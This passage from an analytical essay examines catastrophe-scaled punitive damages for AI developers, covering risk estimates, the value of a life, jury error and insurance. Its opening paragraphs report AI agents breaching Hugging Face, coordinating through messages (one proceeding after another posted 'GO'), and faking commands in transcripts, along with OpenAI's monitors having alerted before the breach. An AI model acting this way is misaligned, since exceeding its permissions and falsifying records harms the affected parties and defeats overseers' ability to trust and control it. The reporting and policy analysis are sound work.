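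OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This finding covers the monitors it had in August, after it had studied the incident. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. A security tool had alerted the company as early as June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and one internal team had seen agents leaving messages in late May.

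The largest gap in the evidence is what the agents would have done with more power. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Neither response shows how many agents would have helped to cause a catastrophe, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. The researchers also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and at least 7% of those transcripts contained commands that the agents under investigation had faked.

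If each of the last three branches could have any probability from 1% to 100%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to 1. For a $1 trillion harm, the award would be between $1 million and $1 trillion. Better evidence about the first three branches would not narrow this range, because the court already treats them as certain or nearly certain.

### Before the failure or after it

A court must also decide whether its risk estimate can use information from the incident. Weil argues that a failure puts the jury in "an improved epistemic position", but the formula uses the risk as it appeared when the system was trained or deployed. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* would let evaluators use the incident to choose which pathways to study, but not to revise their probabilities.

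Weil was less strict in the interview with Filan, saying that a jury can update on how the system failed as long as it does not "over-update". By the time of the trial, there is in a sense no risk that this incident will turn into something worse. But the way a system failed can reveal a danger that its developer knew about or should have found.

At Davis-Besse the difference was very large. The NRC calculated how much several sets of problems increased the risk, and the table combines each increase with a hypothetical $1 trillion harm.

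| Problems counted | Period | Increase in probability | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked nozzles | Six weeks | 6 in a million | $6 million |
| Cracked nozzles | One year | 5 in 100,000 | $50 million |
| Nozzles and corroded vessel head | One year | 6 in 10,000 | $600 million |
| All three problems | One year | 6 in 1,000 | $6 billion |

The NRC describes the first case as comparable to the decision to let the plant operate. The last case includes everything learned later and is 1,000 times higher. About a factor of eight comes from the longer period, and the rest comes from the discoveries.

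Which of these discoveries should count depends on what a careful operator would have known. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* calls the corrosion unforeseen, which favours a low estimate of the probability. But the nozzle had been leaking for years and the debris problem dated from the plant's construction, so better inspections could have found both.

Expert estimates from before the inspection would not have established how likely a catastrophe was. The anti-nuclear group NIRS (2002) quotes NRC staff who put the added risk between 1.1 in a million and 1.3 in 10,000 per year. The later figure is about 46 times the top of that range.

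### Charging for the risk after the failure

For deterrence, a court can use either probability as long as the rest of the calculation matches it. Suppose, in the version of the clinical trial where the scandal had a 10% chance of happening, that a catastrophe could happen only through the same kind of failure. That failure then raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.2% to 2% (0.2% divided by 10%).

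The award also depends on whether CT, the compensable harm in Weil's formula, is the actual $10 million or the expected $1 million.

| Probability used | CT | Award | What the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, before the failure | Actual harm | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 0.2%, before the failure | Expected harm | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 2%, after the failure | Actual harm | $20 billion | $2 billion |
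| 2%, after the failure | Expected harm | $200 billion | $20 billion |

In the two middle rows, the company expects to pay for exactly the risk it created, while in the last row it expects to pay ten times as much. A jury could easily reach the last row's result if one expert testified about the tree and another about expected harm.

The third row has a practical advantage because the jury doesn't have to estimate how likely the scandal was. The jury needs only the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed, which the NRC's method provides. But this approach works only if near-misses reliably lead to lawsuits, and it doesn't charge a developer for catastrophes that would happen without a near-miss first. It also departs from Weil's rule that the probability should be measured from before the failure.

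### Hindsight

Jurors may be unable to ignore a known outcome when they judge how likely it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city's decision not to take a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who considered the question before any flood thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. A majority of those who considered the same evidence after a flood found the city negligent for not taking it, and this group also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. A procedure meant to counteract this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

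In that experiment the disaster had happened. After an AI near-miss, jurors know that the limited harm occurred and the catastrophe did not, so hindsight might make the harm seem more likely than it was and the catastrophe less likely. Both mistakes would favour the company. In the second row of the table, a jury that put the chance of the scandal at 30% instead of 10% would award $6.7 billion instead of $20 billion. But a frightening incident might make jurors overestimate every danger connected with it. The flood experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

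One remedy is to write the tree before anything goes wrong. The NRC keeps a model of each plant, and after an incident its analysts revise the parts the incident affects. A legislature could make AI developers file such a model before each release, so that the jury would start from numbers nobody had chosen with the incident in mind. But companies would have a reason to file low numbers, and the sump at Davis-Besse shows that even a regulator's own figure can be thousands of times too low.

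### What would narrow the range

In the earlier two-part example, the chance that the system was capable of causing a catastrophe was between 1% and 100%, and the chance that a capable system would cause one was between 0.01% and 10%. If the incident proves that the system was capable, only the second range remains. The ratio between the highest and lowest possible awards then falls from 100,000 to 1,000.

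The award based on the mean rises from $3.1 billion to $14.5 billion because the court no longer allows for the chance that the system was harmless. Under Weil's rule, the plaintiffs could claim the higher figure only if a careful developer would have discovered the capability before release.

Narrowing the second range requires evidence of capable systems' behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. If a search of 100,000 runs found no attempt to cause serious harm, investigators could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3 in 100,000 runs. At that rate, a system would make about 300 attempts in ten million runs after release. A court could use the search to set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe only if it also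 knew how often the other barriers would stop an attempt.

Developers can measure how well some of those barriers work by staging escapes. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it could run drills to test how often they do. Suppose experts had put the chance that staff fail to stop an escape anywhere from 1% to 100%. If staff failed in 30 of 300 realistic drills, the court could be 95% confident that the failure rate was between about 7% and 14%. This would reduce the uncertainty about that barrier from a factor of 100 to a factor of 2, at least for escapes that resembled the drills.

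If evidence of this kind eventually narrowed the range for the whole probability to a factor of 15, as at Davis-Besse, the court's choice of rule would matter much less. With the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, an award based on the mean would be only about a third higher than one based on the median, compared with 27 times higher on the illustrative range. An award based on the 95th percentile would be about 2.5 times the mean-based award, compared with 6.5 times on the illustrative range.

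## What dollar figure to put on extinction or collapse

Better evidence could narrow the range of probability estimates for a catastrophe, but Weil's formula also needs the cost, and published figures for that vary even more. Most of the examples so far have used $1 trillion, which is the cost of 100,000 deaths at the $10 million per life used earlier. At the same value per life, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive would cost $80 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's annual output.

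The American judge Richard Posner used a much lower figure in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) explains that Posner took six billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) also uses $50,000 per life but counts everyone who might ever live, which gives $150 quintillion.

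| Figure | Lives counted | Value per life | Total cost | Award at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's clinical trial | Not stated | Not stated | $1 trillion | $1 million |
| Posner | 12 billion | $50,000 | $600 trillion | $600 million |
| Everyone now alive | 8 billion | $10 million | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |
| All present and future people | About 3 quadrillion | $50,000 | $150 quintillion | $150 trillion |

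The highest dollar figure for extinction is 250,000 times the lowest, a wider spread than the illustrative range of probabilities. If a jury could choose any of these figures and any probability in that range, the highest possible award would be 25 billion times the lowest.

Weil's $1 trillion is an average over every uninsurable catastrophe the system might cause, most of them far short of extinction. The average can be that low only if extinction is a very small share of those catastrophes. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, and one in 80,000 of the catastrophes were extinction, it alone would account for the whole $1 trillion.

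### Posner's discount for tiny risks

Posner accepted the usual estimates of a few million dollars per life for ordinary risks, but divided that value by 100 when the probability of death was below one in a million.

Parson is not persuaded by any of Posner's three reasons for valuing a life less when the risk is tiny. Posner pointed out that the studies behind the usual estimates do not cover such small risks. Studies could hardly measure them, because someone who values her life at $5 million would pay only $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Posner also argued that people tend to ignore tiny risks, but they often exaggerate the ones that are unfamiliar, dreaded or beyond their control, as an AI catastrophe would be. Finally, Posner noted that what people will pay stops being proportional to the risk when the risk is large, and reasoned that the same might happen when it is tiny. Parson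 answers that economic theory explains the effect for large risks but implies a constant value per life for risks below about 1 in 1,000.

The discount also makes some smaller disasters count for more than extinction. Posner considered a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people. Its annual probability was about 1 in 250,000, too high for the discount, so he valued each life at $2 million. The total was $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction. If a court copied this rule, damages would jump at a probability of one in a million. With Posner's figure of 12 billion lives, a company would owe about $26 billion if the chance of extinction was 1.1 in a million, but $540 million if it was 0.9 in a million.

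Posner used the discount only to set a lower bound and show that even a cautious figure justified spending more on prevention. An underestimate does not weaken that argument, but it would make an award too small. The discount also would not apply to the clinical trial's 0.2%, which is 2,000 times Posner's threshold.

The dollar value placed on a life can determine whether a project's benefits exceed its expected harm. Posner applied the low figure, $50,000 per life, to a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that some people feared had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. He estimated the collider's net benefit, excluding that risk, at $400 million. One scientific assessment put the chance of disaster at no more than 1 in 500 million per year, which made the expected harm over ten years $10 million. Parson notes that conventional values per life would raise the cost of the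 disaster 40 to 100 times. The expected harm would then be $400 million to $1 billion, enough to cancel the benefit.

### Whether the price of a small risk applies to certain death

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Together they receive $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, although none of them has agreed to die for that amount.

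In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) call the value of a statistical life a local measure, meaning that it describes small changes in risk. Applied to a country's whole population, it can easily exceed the country's output over the next 40 years. They cite a study that put the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but found that people would pay only about $447,000 to escape certain death, because nobody can pay more than they have. At $447,000 each, eight billion lives come to $3.6 quadrillion.

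The plaintiffs have a good reply when the probability is low. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction exposes each person to a one-in-a-million chance of death, and each would pay $10 to avoid that risk. Together, eight billion people would pay $80 billion. We can calculate this without knowing what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck defend using the measure for pandemics on similar grounds.

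The reply gets weaker as the probability rises. Each person would have to be willing to pay $20,000 to avoid a 0.2% risk and $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, and most people do not have $1 million. Weil's formula uses the same cost at every probability. If the cost is meant to reflect what people would pay, the cost per life should be lower for large risks. Posner instead made it lower for tiny ones.

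### Whose lives count

The $10 million figure is based on Americans, who are richer than most people. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Posner valued an American life at $7 million and foreign lives at less. Applying his ratio of $7 million for Americans to $2 million for the world as a whole would reduce the cost of extinction from $80 quadrillion to about $23 quadrillion. Counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States would reduce it to $3.4 quadrillion. Adjusting for income reflects what people can pay, but it also makes it cheaper to impose risks that fall mainly on the poor.

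Future people could matter more than any of this. If 130 million people would be born every year forever, and each life is worth $10 million at birth, those births are worth $1.3 quadrillion a year. Their present value is that amount divided by the discount rate, the percentage by which a life counts for less with each year of delay.

| Discount rate | Present value of future lives | Added to the award at one in a million |
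|---|---|---|
| 3% | $43 quadrillion | $43 billion |
| 1% | $130 quadrillion | $130 billion |
| 0.1% | $1.3 quintillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) notes that economists commonly use discount rates of 2% to 5%, while some argue on ethical grounds for zero. Martin and Pindyck think that no single rate is correct and that policymakers have to choose one. People also disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything. A court that decided they had not would add nothing to the figure for future people.

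### Collapse with survivors

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's people, the threshold in the 2026 expert survey, would cost $8 quadrillion at $10 million per life. That figure excludes losses to the survivors. Posner priced a permanent 20% fall in American output at $67 trillion, using a 3% discount rate. If output recovered fully after 50 years, the cost would still be about $52 trillion, because at that rate losses in the distant future count for little. At a 1% rate, the permanent loss would be about $200 trillion and the 50-year loss about $79 trillion.

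Martin and Pindyck (2020) combine deaths and lost income by finding the fall in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as a given number of deaths. If a life is worth seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, killing 5% of people is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26%, and killing 10% is as bad as cutting it by 41%. These figures assume a moderate aversion to large losses. With a stronger aversion, the 41% falls to 31%.

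People also disagree about how much worse extinction is than collapse. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) treats extinction as a separate class of risk because economies and populations can recover from other disasters. Parson thinks the most important threshold is the destruction of advanced civilisation, not the deaths of the last "hungry bands". A court that agreed with Parson might put nearly as high a dollar figure on a collapse that left a few million survivors as on extinction.

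### When the worst cases have no limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that the expected loss from a catastrophe may be unbounded. This can happen when a risk has a fat tail, meaning that larger disasters are less likely, but not by enough to offset their size. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 billion to the expected harm, so the total grows without limit if the list never ends.

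Weitzman's argument concerned well-being rather than dollars. In many economic models, losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, and the harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. People who have little evidence about how bad a disaster could be must also give some weight to extremely bad ones. Together, these can make the expected loss of well-being infinite.

The model in Martin and Pindyck's 2015 paper shows how suddenly this can happen. The parameter η measures aversion to large losses, and β is lower for disasters with larger average losses and fatter tails. Utility is negative in this model, and a disaster multiplies it on average by

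β / (β + 1 − η)

For a climate catastrophe that destroys 20% of consumption on average, β is 4. Raising η from 2 to 4 then raises the multiplier from 1.33 to 4, and raising η to 4.9 raises it to 40. If η is 5, the expected loss from the same disaster is infinite, so Martin and Pindyck have to assume that tails are not too fat.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result needs very fat tails and an aversion to loss that grows without limit. Taken literally, the result also implies that society would pay almost anything to remove even the tiniest chance of civilisation ending, but nobody behaves that way.

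Weitzman accepted that something had to cap the loss, and likened the cap to a value of a statistical life for all of civilisation. The answer depends heavily on that cap. In the example above, a cap of $80 quadrillion would end the list after five entries, which total $5 billion. If each tenfold increase in harm were only five times less likely, the five entries would total $31 billion, with more than half coming from the largest. A court could avoid an infinite award by putting a finite value on extinction, but it would have to defend that value.

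### What people would give up to avoid catastrophe

Another approach is to ask how much people would sacrifice to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that at $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

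Jones then models how much to spend on reducing the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within about ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The figure drops to 8.3% if a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million, and rises to 29.5% if one future generation also counts. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average was 8.1%. In a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones favours spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

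These spending figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, halves the removable risk, a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The model appears to set ten years of spending against the loss of one year's consumption. The $100,000 figure does not have this problem. It is also the relevant figure for damages, because the expected harm is the same whether or not anyone can reduce the risk.

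Martin and Pindyck (2015) raise a different difficulty: the value of averting several catastrophes together does not equal the sum of the values of averting each one alone. They estimate what share of consumption people would permanently give up to avert each of seven threats, including a pandemic, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe.

| Aversion to large losses | Sum of the seven separate figures | All seven together |
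|---|---|---|
| Moderate (η = 2) | 46.3% | 33.9% |
| Strong (η = 4) | 90.7% | 44.2% |

People who have already given up a third of their consumption to avert some threats have less to spare for the rest. Averting all seven is therefore not the best policy, even though averting any one of them alone would be worth the cost. The value of averting a threat also depends on η. Averting the climate catastrophe is worth 4.8% of consumption with moderate aversion and 18% with strong aversion.

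Under Weil's formula, each jury would price one company's risk as if there were no others, so the awards could together exceed what the public would pay to remove all the risks at once. This hardly matters for a few one-in-a-million risks, but it would matter if many developers each imposed a 1% risk.

### What courts award for a death

Courts and regulators both put a dollar value on deaths, but they measure different losses. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein explain in *Dollars and Death* (2004) that in most states, courts award nothing for what the dead person lost by dying. They mainly compensate survivors for the income and support they lost. A child's death therefore usually brings a smaller award than an adult's, and a foreigner's death abroad often brings less than an American's. Regulators count the value of the life itself and ignore the losses to dependents.

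Applied literally, the courts' method would award almost nothing for extinction, because no dependents would survive. It would award far more for a disaster that killed half of humanity. Weil told Filan that leaving out the value of a life to the person living it is a "weird quirk" that courts should correct regardless of AI, and that correcting it matters more for AI. Posner and Sunstein also want courts to count this loss, and estimate that average damages for a wrongful death would then at least double. Counting it would raise the damages for extinction from almost nothing to quadrillions of dollars.

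Keating, in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, defends the courts' logic on the ground that damages are supposed to repair a loss, and no payment can repair a death. Keating quotes a court's remark that a bereaved family would not have traded their son's life for a billion dollars. But Keating accepts that this deters poorly, and cites the adage that "it is cheaper to kill your victim than to leave him maimed". Keating wants legislatures and agencies to set strict safety standards in advance, and thinks punitive damages can help only a little because they are mainly for seriously wrongful conduct.

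Weil can answer that a catastrophe-scaled award is a charge for imposing a risk, and people do accept money for small risks to their lives. That answer holds for the workers in the earlier example, who agreed to the risk and were paid for it, but not for the people an AI developer endangers, who have neither agreed nor been paid.

### Whether a legislature could fix the figure

Governments have fixed such amounts before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal rules gave each victim's family $250,000 for non-economic losses, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each child. Families were also compensated for lost earnings, so awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. Awards averaged about $2.1 million at a time when the Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at $6 million. Posner and Sunstein observe that a uniform figure is simple to apply and harder for interest groups to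 manipulate, although it ignores differences between cases.

A legislature also has a better claim than a jury to decide whether foreigners and future people count, and at what discount rate. These are largely questions of value, which no expert witness can settle. If a statute set $10 million for every person now alive worldwide and nothing for future people, the parties could no longer argue over whether extinction costs $600 trillion or $150 quintillion.

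They could still argue about how many people the catastrophe would have killed. If the number were between one million and eight billion, the cost would be between $10 trillion and $80 quadrillion, a factor of 8,000. If many people would have survived, the jury would also have to estimate how poor they would have been and for how long. The statute would not narrow the range of probabilities either, so on the illustrative range, the award for a risk of extinction would be anywhere from $80 billion to $8 quadrillion.

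Most of these awards are far more than any company could pay. A developer with $20 billion available could pay in full only if the chance of extinction was at most 1 in 4 million. A legislature might therefore choose a much lower figure, such as $1 trillion for any uninsurable catastrophe. Developers could then pay more of the awards, but a developer would save nothing by reducing a risk of extinction to an equal risk of 100,000 deaths.

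## Whether random errors in awards change how careful firms are

An award that multiplies an uncertain probability by an uncertain cost will contain large errors, whichever rule the court follows. Weil's view that random errors do little harm comes from the standard economic model of accident law. In that model, a firm cares only about its average costs and can pay whatever the court awards. Both assumptions may be false for an AI developer.

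### The model of care

In the model, a firm spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident happens, the firm pays damages D. It chooses the *x* that minimises its expected costs:

*x* + *p*(*x*)D

If D equals the harm, the firm's costs are the same as society's, so it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example of an accident that does 100 units of harm, taken here as $100 million.

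| Care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% | $15 million | $15 million |
| Moderate | $3 million | 10% | $10 million | $13 million |
| High | $6 million | 8% | $8 million | $14 million |

Moderate care is best, because high care costs another $3 million and prevents only $2 million of harm.

Now suppose juries err at random, awarding $20 million half the time and $180 million the other half. The average is still $100 million, so every total in the table stays the same and the firm still chooses moderate care. This holds for any random error that averages to zero, provided the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $10 million.

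The result also holds for awards scaled to catastrophe risk, where care can reduce both the chance of a near-miss and the size of the award. If the jury's figure is the correct one multiplied by a random factor that averages 1 and does not depend on how careful the firm was, the expected award is correct at every level of care. The result does not hold if juries overlook improvements in safety, because the factor then depends on the firm's care.

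### When accuracy is worth having

Random errors in awards can still change how careful firms are when the firms' risks differ. Juries cannot tell apart the two developers described earlier, whose releases carry risks of 0.1% and 0.3%, so they charge each $2 billion. Suppose each developer is certain to have a near-miss without an $800 million safeguard, which would halve both the chance of a near-miss and the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The safeguard would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm at the riskier developer but only $500 million at the safer one. It would save either developer $1 billion in expected damages, so both would buy it, and the safer one would spend $300 million more than the safeguard is worth. If the awards matched each developer's risk, only the riskier one would buy it.

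That improvement depends on the developers knowing their own risks. If neither knows which risk is its own, each expects the safeguard to save $1 billion on average even under accurate awards, and both still buy it. Kaplow and Shavell (1996) conclude in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* that, in general, measuring harm more accurately cannot change a firm's precautions to the extent that the firm did not know how much harm it might cause when it chose them.

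However, accurate awards can give a firm a reason to learn its own risk. In the example, a test that revealed a developer's risk would be worth $150 million to the developer, because it would have a 50% chance of keeping the developer from wasting $300 million. If juries awarded $2 billion against every developer, the test would be worth nothing.

For AI, this means that courts should try hardest to measure what a developer could have learned before release. Precision about anything else mostly adds expense. Kaplow and Shavell point out that parties often spend too much on proving their preferred figure, because they gain from the proof whether or not it affects anyone's care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that the legal system already uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

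### Uncertainty about the standard of care

Random errors do more damage under negligence, where a firm pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that an uncertain standard can distort firms' care even if courts are as likely to demand too much as too little.

In Shavell's example, a third of juries require no care, a third require moderate care and a third require high care. A firm that takes moderate care has a one in three chance of paying for an accident, so it expects to pay $3.3 million in damages on top of the $3 million it spent on care. A firm that takes high care spends $6 million and never pays damages. High care is slightly cheaper for the firm, although moderate care is better for society.

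Uncertainty can also make firms careless. If juries found negligence half the time regardless of what the firm did, no care would cost it $7.5 million, moderate care $8 million and high care $10 million.

Calfee and Craswell describe the balance between these effects with a formula. Let *r* be how risky the firm's conduct is, L(*r*) the expected harm, and F(*r*) the probability that a court finds the firm negligent. At the level of risk that is best for society, the firm gains by taking slightly more risk if

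[1 − F(*r*)] × L′(*r*) > F′(*r*) × L(*r*)

The left side is the part of the extra harm that the firm expects to escape paying for. The right side is the added chance of liability multiplied by the total expected harm. When much harm remains possible even with the best precautions, the right side tends to be larger and firms take too much care. This could easily be true of advanced AI, since nobody knows how to remove the risk of catastrophe entirely.

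Other scholars disagree about the right side. In *Legal Error*, Schwartz (1998) recounts Marcel Kahan's example of a cricket ground whose fence is lower than the law requires. A ball flies over the fence and injures someone, but it would have cleared a legal fence too. The low fence did not cause the injury, so the owner should not pay for it. If courts charge firms only for harm that the required care would have prevented, firms have no reason to take too much care. Under this rule, moderate care in the example with three kinds of jury costs the firm about $3.7 million, compared with $4 million for no care and $6 million for high care.

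Schwartz finds this persuasive in principle but suspects that courts award damages for all the harm when they cannot tell which part the required care would have prevented. An AI case would probably raise this problem, because a court would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe both for the system as released and for the same system with better safeguards.

The same problem can arise under strict liability if punitive damages depend on a threshold, such as recklessness or a "substantial risk". A developer near the threshold would not know whether it faced a $10 million award or a $2 billion one, and might spend heavily to stay well below the threshold. Weil's version has no such threshold, so only the size of the award is uncertain.

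### Firms that fear a large award

A risk-averse firm treats an uncertain award as worse than paying its average for certain. Shavell (2002) notes that a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability deters such a firm more than a certain liability of $10,000.

How much worse uncertainty makes the prospect of an award depends on the award's size relative to the firm's wealth. Suppose a firm's utility is the square root of its wealth, a simple way to model risk aversion. The average award in the illustrative range is $8.7 billion. A firm with $200 billion would dislike facing an award from that range as much as a certain loss of $9.2 billion. For a firm with $100 billion, the equivalent certain loss is $10.4 billion.

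A firm like this may take more care than is worthwhile, or give up the activity. The $200 billion firm would cancel a release that would earn it $9 billion, even though the expected harm is less than that. Calfee and Craswell find that under a negligence rule, risk aversion adds to the pressure to take too much care.

Economists often treat large companies as risk-neutral because their shareholders can spread their money over many firms. But each manager has only one job. Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion and its managers will lose their jobs if it goes bankrupt. They would keep their jobs after a fixed award of $8.7 billion, whereas an award drawn from the illustrative range would have a 14% chance of bankrupting the firm. If the developer could pay only $5 billion, the uncertainty would help the managers, because the fixed award would bankrupt the firm, while an award from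 the range would have only a 26% chance of doing so.

Insurance could remove the fear of a large award. Shavell (2008) shows that if insurers can observe a firm's care and price the risk fairly, a risk-averse firm will buy full cover and take the same care as a risk-neutral one. But American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages, so developers might have to bear this risk themselves.

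### Firms that cannot pay

Limited assets have the opposite effect, because a firm ignores any part of an award that it cannot pay (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). If some possible awards exceed what the firm can pay, it expects to pay less under a random award than under a fixed award of the same average size.

Take a risk-neutral developer that can pay $10 billion. A fifth of the illustrative range produces awards above that amount, and the developer pays $10 billion in each of those cases, which adds $2 billion to its expected payment. The rest of the range adds the same $0.87 billion as before. The developer therefore expects to pay about $2.9 billion, a third of the full $8.7 billion. For awards spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from *a* to *b*, a firm that can pay K expects to pay

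[K − *a* + K × ln(*b*/K)] / ln(*b*/*a*)

The table compares developers of different sizes. The last column shows the certain loss that each developer would find equally bad under the square-root model of risk aversion.

| The firm can pay | Payment if the award is always $8.7 billion | Expected payment if the award is random | Equally bad certain loss for a risk-averse firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
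| $10 billion | $8.7 billion | $2.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| $30 billion | $8.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $8.7 billion |
| $50 billion | $8.7 billion | $7.4 billion | $10.7 billion |
| $200 billion | $8.7 billion | $8.7 billion | $9.2 billion |

For a risk-averse firm with about $30 billion, the two effects cancel. Smaller firms are too careless and somewhat larger ones too cautious, even though they all face the same unbiased distribution of awards. A different degree of risk aversion would change the amount at which the effects cancel, and courts couldn't be expected to know that amount for a particular developer.

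Precautions effectively cost slightly less for a firm that might go bankrupt, because it would have lost the money anyway if the accident happened. This gives the firm a reason to take more care, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that the effect is small when accidents are rare. At an accident probability of 0.2%, a $1 million precaution effectively costs the firm $998,000. The same paper reports strong evidence from environmental law that limited assets weaken deterrence, and that compulsory insurance can help.

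### Errors that average out and errors that courts share

A firm faces less risk from several small, independent awards than from one large award with the same average total. A single award on the illustrative range has a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically are from the average) of about $19 billion. If the firm instead faced ten independent awards, each drawn from a range a tenth as high, the average total would still be $8.7 billion, but the standard deviation would fall to $6 billion. With a hundred such awards, each drawn from a range a hundredth as high, it would fall to $1.9 billion. A risk-averse firm would have less risk to worry about, and a firm with limited assets would pay more of what it owed.

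Averaging cancels out the juries' errors only if those errors are independent. If every jury relies on an evaluation method that makes catastrophe look three times as likely as it is, the average total is $26 billion, however many cases there are. More cases make the overcharge more certain, and developers that see the pattern will cancel releases that should go ahead.

Errors in AI awards are likely to be partly shared across cases. Juries in different states would hear from the same small group of experts, who would cite many of the same forecasts and tests. If the whole field is wrong about how dangerous AI is, all the awards will be wrong in the same direction.

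### How common near-misses have to be

A firm can face many small awards instead of a few large ones only if near-misses are much more common than catastrophes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil explains that punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 near-misses for every uninsurable catastrophe. If there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

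The reasoning is simple. If there are *n* near-misses per catastrophe and the catastrophe costs M, each near-miss must lead to an award of M/*n* for developers to expect to pay the full cost. If a developer and its insurer can pay at most K, M/*n* cannot exceed K, so the largest harm the awards can cover is *n* × K. At an insurable limit of $10 billion:

| Near-misses per catastrophe | Largest harm covered | Share of a $1 trillion harm charged |
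|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | 10% |
| 50 | $500 billion | 50% |
| 100 | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | 100% |

For extinction at $80 quadrillion, there would have to be eight million near-misses per catastrophe.

These are ratios of probabilities, so a developer does not need to have 1,000 incidents. Weil told Filan that a system only needs a high probability of a near-miss before any catastrophe. In the clinical trial, a 100% chance of a near-miss and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe give a ratio of 500. If the chance of the near-miss was only 10%, the ratio would be 50 and the necessary award would be $20 billion. A developer limited to $10 billion would pay half of that.

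Random errors make this limit more restrictive. With 100 near-misses per $1 trillion catastrophe, the correct award is $10 billion, which is exactly the limit. If juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion, the developer pays either $2 billion or $10 billion. It pays $6 billion on average, which covers only 60% of the risk it creates.

Unreported near-misses also make the required award more likely to exceed what a developer can pay. Shavell (2008) explains that if only a fraction *q* of near-misses lead to an award, courts should divide the damages by *q*. If half go unpunished, each award should double, but a developer that could barely afford the original award could not pay twice as much.

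Developers can also change the ratio themselves by preventing near-misses without doing much to prevent catastrophe, as Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. If a developer prevented nine-tenths of its near-misses this way, the ratio in the clinical trial would fall from 500 to 50. The elasticity terms in Weil's formula are meant to discourage this, but a developer with no near-misses pays nothing.

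### How much AI insurance there is

Developers could pay larger awards if they had more insurance, but some insurers are withdrawing from AI risk while others sell cover specifically for it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements up to mid-2026. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, and Armilla launched an AI liability policy backed by Lloyd's of London in April 2025. However, the insurance data firm Verisk has published standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so whether they would pay depends on how a court interprets them.

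According to the paper, the most serious new problem is that many businesses rely on the same few foundation models. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

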